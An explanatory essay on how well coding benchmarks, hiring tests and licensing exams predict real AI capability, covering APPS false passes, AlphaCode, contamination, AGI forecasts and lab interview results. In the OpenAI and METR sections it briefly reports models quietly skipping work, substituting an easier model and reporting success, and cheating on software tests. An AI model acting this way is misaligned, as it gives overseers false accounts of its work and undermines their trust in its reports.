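A test catches a mistake only if its input triggers it. About a third of the APPS test problems have just two or three tests, so Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 18 problems of this kind that GPT-Neo had passed, and found that half of the programs were wrong. They reported false-positive rates below 1% because they divided the number of wrong programs by the number of all problems with so few tests, and GPT-Neo had failed nearly all of those. This is a fair way to estimate how many points the errors add to the score, but 9 out of 18 is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether a passing program works.

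Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They took 50 APPS problems that one of their models had solved and read one accepted program for each. They judged 60% of the programs incorrect and another 10% correct but too slow. The model had written 10,000 programs per problem, so incorrect ones had many chances to pass the tests. A model that usually writes a correct program on its first attempt would have a much lower share of false passes, so the 60% figure does not apply to recent systems.

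One of GPT-2's successes shows that a slow program can pass. The problem gives a string of digits and asks how many of its substrings are even numbers. A number is even whenever its last digit is, so one pass through the string is enough. GPT-2's program instead converted every substring to a number and tested it, which would take about 50 million conversions for 10,000 digits. It passed all 18 tests. Slow programs can fail stricter tests, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex often found a correct method that was too slow to pass.

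### APPS in a definition of general AI

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus concern general AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about the easier milestone. The second question omits "weakly" and has harder criteria, which are also used in *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, another forecasting site. Each question requires a single unified system to meet four conditions. "Unified" means that the system cannot be a bundle of separate programs and should be able, for instance, to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or report on its progress while it builds something.

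| Question | Condition | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Arguable: GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test under different rules |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | Fine-tuned models have done this |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Models reach the score, but outsiders can't check the training data |
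| Weakly general | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No well-known demonstration under these limits |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges told to unmask the machine | No well-known demonstration |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | No well-known demonstration |
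| General | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 90% on average | Models reach the average; the minimum for every subject is less clear |
| General | Score at least 90% strict accuracy on APPS interview problems with one attempt each | Unclear, for lack of recent scores |

Two of these conditions depend on the quality of tests that others wrote. A 2024 study of MMLU by Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, so a model with perfect knowledge of virology might still miss the 75% minimum. For APPS, the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a 2023 result in which GPT-4, using the CodeChain method, scored 55.0% on interview problems and 23.3% on competition problems. The same row gives an overall score of 61.5%, which is too high for the benchmark's normal mix of its three difficulty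 levels, so the figures probably come from different sets of problems. Today's best models would almost certainly beat 55%. Because researchers have moved on to newer benchmarks, a model may already be able to reach 90% without anyone having published the result.

Requiring four very different achievements is a better test than requiring any one of them. A shortcut that works on programming problems won't help a system assemble a model car. If a system without general ability had an even chance of meeting each condition, and the chances were independent, it would meet all four only about 6% of the time. But the chances aren't independent when a developer can train one system on each kind of task. The physical task and the long conversation with hostile judges are harder to prepare for in this way than the two fixed sets of questions.

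In an October 2025 copy of Metaculus's page, the community's median dates were 17 October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. In Metaculus's July 2026 list of questions on AGI, they were 23 August 2028 and October 2032. The easier milestone had moved ten months later and the harder one eight months earlier. Models improved a great deal over that period, so the first change probably does not reflect a loss of confidence in AI. Forecasters may doubt that anyone will soon run an old video game or a discontinued chatbot contest under the required conditions. People who quote only the title of such a question tend to leave out that its date is a forecast about the listed tests.

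### A bet on benchmarks

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used APPS in a wager. Someone had claimed on the forum LessWrong that there was a more than 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was much too high, and offered to bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by a set date:

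- a model scores above 80% in every MMLU subject;
- a model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator;
- a model gets above 80% strict accuracy on APPS competition problems, with one attempt each;
- a model wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a laboratory trains one model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion;
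- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people accepted. One staked $500 against their $500 on the period to January 2026, and the other staked $1,500 against their $500 on the period to January 2030. The second bet was worthwhile for them if they had only a better than 25% chance of winning, and Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose it.

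Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before either deadline and before two of the milestones had occurred. They would very probably have lost the 2026 bet anyway, since models passed 90% on MATH, and in July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the Olympiad.

Barnett explained that he had relied on descriptions of MATH as a very difficult dataset. When he finally downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine calculation. The previous best score of 6.9% had looked like evidence of difficulty, but it came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a weak model even then. He had also missed Li and colleagues' finding that wrong programs could pass the APPS tests. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still thought he had judged correctly.

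The bet also had a logical weakness. Barnett said that the seven tasks would be trivial for a system with general intelligence and very easy for one a few steps away from it. If so, continued failure would have been good evidence that general AI was still distant. But systems far from general intelligence might also be able to do the tasks, in which case success would not be good evidence that general AI was close. Some readers rejected even the inference from failure, arguing that a dangerous AI might be excellent at software and still unable to wash dishes.

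Losing did change Barnett's forecasts, by an amount that depended on how general AI was defined. He said that over two years his median date had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if general AI meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. He thought regulation, war and other obstacles could delay that transformation until decades after impressive software existed.

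### AlphaCode and contest programming

While forecasters were betting on APPS, researchers were already testing models in real programming contests. Codeforces holds weekly contests in which competitors have about three hours to solve five to ten new problems. DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to do about as well as an ordinary human entrant. Li and colleagues, who built it, called such problems "a meaningful benchmark for many aspects of intelligence".

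In one of the problems AlphaCode solved, you type a string of letters, but may press backspace instead of any of them. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen. The task is to decide whether you can end up with a given target string. Trying every combination of key presses is impractical for a long string, because each extra letter doubles the number of combinations. Comparing the two strings from the end is much quicker. If the last letters match, you move on to the next pair. If they don't, you must press backspace instead of the last letter of the original string, which also removes the letter before it, so you skip both. To get "bb" from "ababa", you would skip the final "a" and the "b" before it, then the next "a" and "b", which leaves a single "a", so the target can't be reached.

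AlphaCode found solutions in a very unusual way for a programmer:

1. DeepMind trained a model on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub, then on past contest problems and people's solutions to them.
2. For each new problem, the model wrote a very large number of programs, up to a million in some experiments.
3. The system ran them on the examples in the problem statement and threw away those that failed, which was about 99%.
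4. It ran the rest on further inputs, which another model had invented, and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
5. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Correct programs tend to agree with each other, while wrong ones can be wrong in many different ways.

In ten simulated contests from December 2021, an average of 54.3% of entrants did better than AlphaCode. Its estimated rating was 1238, higher than 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Strong competitors probably enter more often, so an average rank in a contest is harder to achieve than the same rank among all users. In the contests, AlphaCode ranked around the middle of a group who had chosen to compete, many of whom could presumably do other programming work. Matching their rank did not mean that AlphaCode could do that work too.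 It needed a complete problem statement with worked examples, and a way to discard nearly all the programs it wrote.

The system solved many more problems when it could write more programs for each one. On one set of new problems, the best version solved 21.0% when it could write 1,000 programs per problem and 34.2% when it could write a million. In both cases, it submitted at most ten programs per problem.

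### Old problems and new ones

Contest problems and their solutions stay online for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation was unlikely to explain all of their models' results, because scores fell as problems got harder, whereas a model that had memorised answers should do equally well at every level. The argument is suggestive, but easy problems may have more copies and explanations online, which would make them easier to memorise.

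A better check is to compare a model's results on problems from before and after the end of its training data. If it does well on the old problems and badly on equally hard new ones, it has probably relied on having seen the old ones. Horace He, a co-author of the APPS paper, tried this with GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. He reported that, among the easiest Codeforces problems, it solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

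Twenty problems is a small sample, but luck is very unlikely to explain the split. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve any of the twenty, the probability that its ten successes would all be old problems would be 1 in 184,756. A difference in difficulty could have contributed, but all twenty came from the easiest group, so contamination is the most natural explanation.

Li and colleagues had kept the final test problems out of AlphaCode's training data by training only on data from 14 July 2021 or earlier and testing on problems that appeared after 21 September. AlphaCode solved 29.6% of these problems when it generated 100,000 programs for each. So a language model could solve some new contest problems a year before GPT-4 failed at easy ones, though AlphaCode had special training and far more attempts.

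LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds the date check into the benchmark. It keeps collecting problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each one appeared, so testers can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends. Some models scored much lower on problems published after about that date. LiveCodeBench Pro followed in June 2025 with harder problems from Codeforces and international contests. Former olympiad medallists helped classify the problems. At launch, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones on its first attempt.

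Models soon passed that limit. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems within the five hours allowed, while the best student team solved 11. The problems were new, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. In November, Google reported a LiveCodeBench Pro rating of 2,439 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale modelled on the one that rated AlphaCode at 1,238.

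Contamination was a good explanation of GPT-4's results on old problems in 2023, but it does not explain these later results, because the newer models can solve very hard contest problems they have not seen before. They may have trained on thousands of other contest problems, as human finalists do, so it is unclear how much that practice helps with anything else.

### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, offered an answer in a November 2025 podcast interview with Patel, titled *Ilya Sutskever*. He imagined two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Asked which would have the better career, Patel chose the second. Sutskever agreed and said that current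 models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate more.

Sutskever tried to explain why models did so well on difficult tests while their economic effect lagged behind. His example was a coding assistant that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He suspected that developers choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind because they want good scores when they release a model, which Patel jokingly described as the researchers, rather than the models, gaming the reward.

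The comparison is persuasive about what we can learn from a score. If two people reach the same standard but one needed a hundredth of the practice, that person probably learns faster, which is useful in most jobs. An employer who sees only the contest result can't tell them apart, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule illustrated.

This doesn't show that the practice made the first student worse at other work. It also doesn't show that the student lacked talent, since very talented people also practise for 10,000 hours. Sutskever and Patel were relying on intuition about the two careers, without data on real competitors.

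The comparison also poorly describes how models learn. A student who did nothing but contest problems would know little else, whereas a language model has first trained on an enormous range of text. Patel raised this point when he asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever replied that such a student has "it", a quality he remembered in a fellow student. He also said he did not think a model's early training had a human equivalent.

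In developing AlphaCode, Li and colleagues gave several versions of a model the same training on contest problems but different training beforehand. With 100,000 programs generated per problem, the version with no earlier training solved 10.5% of new problems. The version first trained on Python code solved 15.5%, the one trained on a broad collection of mostly ordinary text solved 21.2%, and the one trained on code in many languages solved 21.5%. General training therefore roughly doubled the score, so even this early system's ability did not come only from practice on contest problems. But the experiment measured only how much other knowledge helps with contests, while Sutskever's claim was that practice at contests does little for other work.

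To test that claim, a developer could drill one of two copies of a model on contest problems, then compare both on programming work unlike a contest. If the drilled copy did much better, the comparison with the first student would be misleading. Sutskever cited no such experiment. OpenAI said that it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC, which is some evidence against its models being narrow specialists, but it did not disclose how many contest problems its general training had included.

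## Hiring tests at OpenAI and Anthropic given to their own models

The interview-level problems in APPS came from contest websites, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested their models on questions from their own hiring tests. Both companies also employ people in the jobs these tests are for and use their models for parts of the work, so readers can compare a pass with what the models could do afterwards, which they could not do from the line about ChatGPT in Google's document.

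### OpenAI's research-engineer interview

Research engineers at an AI company write and run the code for experiments that train and test models. OpenAI tested whether a model could pass its interview for this job, using 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its internal question bank. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), a safety document published in December 2024 for the reasoning model o1, describes the results. OpenAI wanted to know how close the model was to improving AI systems without human help, and it listed the interview as a measure of basic expertise on short tasks.

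OpenAI reported the coding results at pass@128, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of o1's 128 attempts was correct. It used this measure because the interview questions include unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. Anyone who has the tests can run all 128 programs and submit one that passes. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, OpenAI reported pass@1 because the model doesn't have access to the tests.

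The choice can make a huge difference to the score. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt:

```
pass@1    =  5%
pass@128  =  1 − (1 − 0.05)^128  =  1 − 0.95^128  ≈  99.9%
```

A model that fails 19 times out of 20 would therefore look almost perfect on pass@128. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that all the problems are equally hard for the model. If the model always solved one problem in twenty and never solved the others, its pass@1 and pass@128 would both be 5%. Human applicants can run the tests too, but they can't write 128 separate solutions in an hour, so pass@128 is a poor way to compare a model with them. Allowing 128 attempts also gives wrong programs more chances to pass the tests, as happened with AlphaCode.

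o1 had clearly improved even without this help. With one attempt at each coding problem it outperformed GPT-4o by 10%, and on the multiple-choice questions it did so by 18%. OpenAI concluded that leading models excel at self-contained machine-learning problems. It also warned that interview questions take about an hour while real research takes from a month to more than a year, so a strong interview does not necessarily mean that a model can handle longer work.

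Other results in the card supported the warning. OpenAI gave its models practical jobs, such as renting a computer with a particular graphics chip or setting up a server to run the language model Mistral 7B. The automatic grader sometimes recorded a pass on the server task, but when staff read those attempts, they found that the model had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several runs it had set up an easier model instead of Mistral 7B. OpenAI did not count any of these attempts as passes.

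Few engineers would quietly install the wrong software and report the job done, so an interviewer has little reason to check human candidates for this.

### Near-perfect scores in April 2025

Four months later, in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (April 2025), OpenAI reported near-perfect coding scores for both models and wrote that the evaluation seemed to be saturated. On the multiple-choice questions, every model since o1 had scored about the same. OpenAI repeated its warning about one-hour questions.

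Eighteen problems is a small sample. Suppose a model solves all of them, and treat them as a random selection from the questions OpenAI might have asked. If the model's true success rate on such questions is p, its chance of a perfect score is p¹⁸. The lowest rate that would produce a perfect score at least one time in twenty is:

```
p^18 = 0.05
p    = 0.05^(1/18)  ≈  0.85
```

A perfect score on 18 problems gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 85% on the model's success rate, so the model could still fail about 15% of similar questions. If it got one of the 18 wrong, the bound would fall to about 76%. The bound depends on how OpenAI defines success, and for o1 it counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 programs was correct.

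More interview questions would have narrowed this range but would not have shown whether the models could do the job. Two other tests in the same card gave OpenAI better evidence about that.

One evaluation used pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues review before accepting. OpenAI took changes its employees had made, put the code back to its earlier state and gave the model a written description of what to change. The model edited the files, and hidden tests checked the result. o3 succeeded on 44% of these tasks and o4-mini on 39%. Even in this evaluation, a person had already decided what needed changing and described it clearly.

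The other test, PaperBench, is closer to research. The model must replicate 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. Graders divide the work into 8,316 items and give partial credit, so a score of 24% doesn't mean that the model replicated about five of the papers. The older o1 had scored 23%, so the newer models showed almost no progress on this test, although they were better at repairing software. OpenAI described well-specified coding tasks as "much simpler than the work of a competent autonomous research assistant".

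Small error rates are one possible reason why a model could do so well for an hour and so badly on a long project. Suppose it has a 98% chance of getting through each hour of work without a mistake, and a project takes 160 hours, or about a working month. If every hour must succeed, and the hours are independent, its chance of finishing is:

```
0.98^160  ≈  0.04
```

To have a 50% chance of finishing, the model would need to get through 99.6% of hours without a mistake. An 18-question interview could not distinguish that rate from 98%, or even from 90%.

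The calculation understates the chance of success for any system that corrects its own errors, because it assumes that a mistake in any hour makes the project fail. A programmer runs the code, sees it fail and fixes it. Suppose the model still makes a mistake in 2% of hours but later repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.2% of hours then leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.998¹⁶⁰, or about 73%. Halving the number of mistakes without repairing any would raise it only to about 20%.

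So a model's ability to notice that something has gone wrong may matter more than a slightly lower error rate. The interview is a poor measure of this ability because it comes with tests that identify the errors. A research project often has no such tests, and a result caused by an error may look like an ordinary disappointing one. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth hour is no harder than the first, and that someone has already divided the project into hour-long pieces, though dividing it up is a large part of a researcher's job.

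### The tests that replaced the interview

By December 2025 OpenAI had dropped the interview from its self-improvement tests. Its card for GPT-5.2 included a much harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which consists of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, such as a training run that slowed down unexpectedly or a subtle bug. The model gets the code and the records of the run and has to explain the cause. The best score in that card was 8%, by an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2-Codex had the best score, 8.33%, which is fewer than two of the 20 problems.

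In the same two cards, OpenAI defined its "High" level of self-improvement capability as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer. It ruled out that either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 had reached that level. By then, its models had been scoring nearly perfectly on the coding part of the research-engineer interview for most of a year.

The gap between the near-perfect interview scores and the 8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A exaggerates the difference between passing the interview and doing the job, although the models probably did lack an important ability. When OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it dropped OpenAI-Proof Q&A because a review had found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. It did not say how many. If half of them were impossible, a model that scored 8.33% had solved about 17% of the rest. OpenAI had also chosen problems that took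 a whole team more than a day, and a single human engineer might not have solved many of them either. People tend to check for faulty questions when a score looks too high, and they should also do so when it looks too low.

Models usually failed the pull-request test at first. By March 2026 OpenAI was using a similar test, Monorepo-Bench, with tasks from a large internal collection of code, and by July that was becoming saturated too. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but in about 15 months models seem to have gone from usually failing to usually succeeding at writing a described change to OpenAI's code.

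OpenAI now uses five tests that it considers closer to complete pieces of research. The table includes results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Sol is the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days | Astra scored 78.05% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Sol and Astra both performed strongly |
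| NanoGPT | Shorten the training of a small language model, using one graphics chip | Astra beat Sol; the best human solution scores 72.38% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an existing small model within five hours | Sol beat GPT-5.5 but often kept to a narrow set of strategies |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Compete in 72 data-science contests | Closer to saturation than the original version |

Astra's debugging score corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI considers this a meaningful improvement on Sol but below its indicative threshold for the High level. The NanoGPT score is the share of training time saved, so the best human solution cuts the time by about 72%. OpenAI notes that doing well on this small task does not show that a model can design and run full-scale training.

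These tests sample the job much better than the interview did, but the model still works on a problem that someone has chosen, with a clear measure of success. On PostTrainBench Lite, Sol sometimes tuned its work too narrowly to that measure, which OpenAI called a poor research decision that also hurt its results.

Some evidence comes from actual use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out a later stage of a smaller model's training from only a brief prompt, finding the settings, selecting the chips and running the training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified this account. METR (2026), an independent AI evaluator, judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Sol cheated so often in METR's software tests that METR did not trust its usual estimate of how long a task the model could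 complete, and METR relied partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic's test was harder than OpenAI's interview and more like the job. It was for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In late 2023, the company was about to take on far more of these chips and did not have enough people to make full use of them (Hume, 2026, *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*). Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test.

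He wrote a simulator of an imaginary accelerator. Applicants receive a program for it that follows paths through a tree of data correctly but slowly. They have to rewrite the program to do the same work in as few clock cycles (ticks of the chip) as possible. Their score is the number of cycles it takes.

The chip can do several things at once, and most of the skill is in keeping all its parts busy. As a much simpler example, suppose a program must add 1 to each of 64 numbers. If it loads a number, adds 1 and stores the result, one step per cycle, the job takes 192 cycles. If each instruction can handle eight numbers together, the job takes 24. If the chip can also load one group while adding 1 to the previous group and storing the group before that, the job takes 10. The real program is harder to rearrange, because the result of each lookup in the tree determines where the next lookup is.

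Hume avoided problems that require a single clever idea, because success on those depends too much on luck. He wanted a wide spread of scores and enough depth that even strong applicants would not finish everything. Applicants originally had four hours and could use AI tools, as they would at work. The first version also contained a bug they had to find before they could begin.

About 1,000 people took the test over the next year and a half, and Hume says it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance team. One early applicant scored far above the others. After joining, he immediately began speeding up programs and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Because of their scores, Anthropic felt able to hire several of the team's best performers straight from university with little on their CVs.

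This is good anecdotal evidence that the test predicted performance in people. But Hume gives no correlation, and he was judging a test he had designed. Anthropic could also observe the later work only of the people it hired, who had mostly scored well, which is the range restriction that Sackett and colleagues discuss. Still, the story about the compiler bug shows why a work sample can be so useful, since the high scorer could deal with a bug that was not on the test.

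### How Claude caught up with the applicants

By May 2025, when Anthropic's best released model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than half of the applicants would have done better by leaving the whole test to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit files and run programs. Hume then tried an early copy of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost any applicant had written in four hours.

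He made a second version that started where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. He removed the parts it had already solved, added new features to the simulated chip, and cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because four hours was hard to schedule. This version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code, and it remained useful for several months.

An early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory could not supply data any faster. Hume says most people reach the same conclusion, but there are tricks that get around the limit. When he told Claude how few cycles were possible, it found such a trick. By the end of two hours, it had matched the best human score within the time limit, set by someone who had made heavy use of an earlier Claude model.

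Hume's hint matters when judging this session because he told Claude that a trick existed, though not what it was, and a performance engineer usually has to discover both. Anthropic later ran the model without Hume in a test harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, and confirmed that it could beat people in two hours.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, said that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the test's time limit. A footnote explained that the system made multiple attempts and selected from among them. That is reasonable for this job, since an engineer can count each program's cycles and keep the fastest, but no applicant can work that way. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that the test leaves out collaboration, communication and the instincts people develop over years.

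In January 2026, people still had the advantage over Claude when there was no time limit. Hume wrote that the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even after many hours. Anthropic released the original test publicly and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles, Claude's best result at the launch of Opus 4.5, to send in their code and a CV.

Newer models have since improved on that result. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes a community leaderboard for the released test and lists 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after one four-hour session. Mintlify gives the starting points for comparison.

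| Cycles | Solution | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 147,734 | Starting program | Released test |
| 18,532 | Starting program | Two-hour version |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in Anthropic's harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
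| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,378 | Claude Opus 4.8 | One three-hour session |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |
| 999 | Claude Fable 5 | One four-hour session |

The final scores are comparable even though the starting programs differ, because the released test uses the same simulated chip as the two-hour version. Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than Opus 4.5's best result. Paradigm cautions that its model results are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Fable 5 also appeared months after Anthropic released the test, so its training data may have included other people's solutions. Hume described a human lead in January but did not give the fastest person's score, so it isn't clear whether 999 cycles beats it.

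The released test has also become a weaker measure of people. In *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, Tejo says that when he first opened the test, he had no idea what the words meant. With AI help and no time limit, he got to 1,474 cycles, just low enough to qualify for contacting Anthropic. He may have learned a lot, but an employer who saw only his score could not tell how much of the skill was his.

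### The third version and the work that remained

After Opus 4.5, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people at Anthropic were still doing important work alongside AI. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude did alone. Hume worried that Claude worked too fast for this. People typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem, so an applicant might do best by just watching Claude work.

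Hume first tried a new problem based on one of the trickiest optimisations he had done at Anthropic. Claude found an approach he had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule out that approach, and Claude solved the new version when he let it think for longer. Hume realised that engineers working on many kinds of chip had struggled with the same difficulty, so Claude had plenty of their experience to draw on.

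Hume made his next test deliberately strange, inspired by a series of programming games in which the player has only a handful of odd instructions. Applicants solve a set of puzzles using as few instructions as possible, and have to make their own debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first medium-hard puzzle he tried on it, and his colleagues could outperform it on the set. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work. He wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have", and was sorry that the test no longer resembled the job.

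In Sackett and colleagues' terms, Anthropic had replaced a sample of the job with a sign of ability. The puzzles may be a good sign in people, since someone who can master a bizarre set of instructions in two hours can probably learn a new chip. But Claude's failure at them was weak evidence about whether it could do performance engineering, because Hume had chosen puzzles unlike anything in its training data, and much of the real work resembles problems engineers have written about for years. A company that wants to know how much of the job a model can do would learn more from the abandoned versions of the test.

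Hume also describes the work that human engineers still did in January 2026. They did difficult debugging, designed systems, analysed performance, and worked out how to verify that systems were correct and how to make Claude's code simpler and more elegant. He says these things are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. A two-hour test had therefore never measured most of this work well, even in people.

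### What passing foretold

Hume's history of Anthropic's interviews gives a rough idea of the delay between passing a test and doing the work. In 2023 the company's live interview questions used common programming tasks that early Claude models could solve easily. He wrote a harder question that year, and Claude 3 Opus beat the first of its two parts, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the second. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into the shared codebase, in the low single digits of percent before February 2025. Anyone who concluded in 2023 that a model able to answer the interview questions could do an Anthropic engineer's job would have been wrong for well over a year.

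The share then rose quickly. By May 2026, according to the same publication, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code, a year after Opus 4 had beaten almost all applicants on the take-home test. Better tools probably account for part of the rise, since a model that can only answer questions in a chat window can't contribute much code, however capable it is.

The share of code a model writes can overstate how much of an engineer's work it does. If writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's time, a model that writes 80% of the code frees at most 32% of the week, minus the time spent checking the results. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure closer to the whole job, estimating that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and nobody outside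 the company has verified them. Even if the figure is too high by half, the increase is large for six months.

OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. It announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. By March 2028, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher that would need much less of this help.

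An intern that needs help partway through the day is still useful, and the help may take only a few minutes. But the people who choose the task and notice when it has gone wrong are supplying skills the interview didn't test, so it is hard to tell from such figures how well the system would do alone.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had them take each project through to a paper. The agents did all the engineering. The people who had done the original research then judged the two AI-written papers and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

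Two papers are far too few to estimate how often AI systems can produce good research, and the original researchers may have judged work on their own questions strictly. Conferences also reject many papers written by people. Still, consistent with the other evidence, the agents could do the part of the job that coding interviews test, but their results fell short as research.

Models passed the hiring tests at OpenAI and Anthropic before they took over a substantial part of the work there, though they have not replaced the people who do it. Someone who dismissed the 2024 and 2025 results as mere test-taking would have been badly surprised by 2026. It is less clear how useful the tests were for predicting this change. Interview scores and the share of code written by AI both rose as models improved, so high scores would have come first even if the interviews had measured only a small part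 of what the job requires. The delay at these two companies is also not a reliable guide to the delay elsewhere, because software is unusually easy for a computer to check and both companies had strong reasons to automate their own work first.

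## Bar and medical licensing exams

People in the United States generally have to pass an exam before they can practise law or medicine. These exams screen entrants to a profession roughly as a coding interview screens applicants to one employer. Language models now pass the exams in both fields, but the exams, like coding interviews, cover only part of the job. In medicine, a model that is able to produce the right answer can also leave the person consulting it no better off, because that person has to describe the symptoms and then decide what to do with the reply.

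### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and claimed that it had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. The law professors Daniel Katz and Michael Bommarito had run the test with the legal technology company Casetext. According to Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Casetext and a Stanford research centre called the result "a watershed moment".

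Half of the marks on the Uniform Bar Exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270, and ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that GPT-4 cleared even Arizona's high threshold of 273.

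GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam is much less certain than its pass. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, showed that a score of 298 is near the 90th percentile on a chart of February scores on the Illinois bar exam. Most February candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 on the February chart and 282 on a July one, so the same score ranks much higher among February candidates.

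Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

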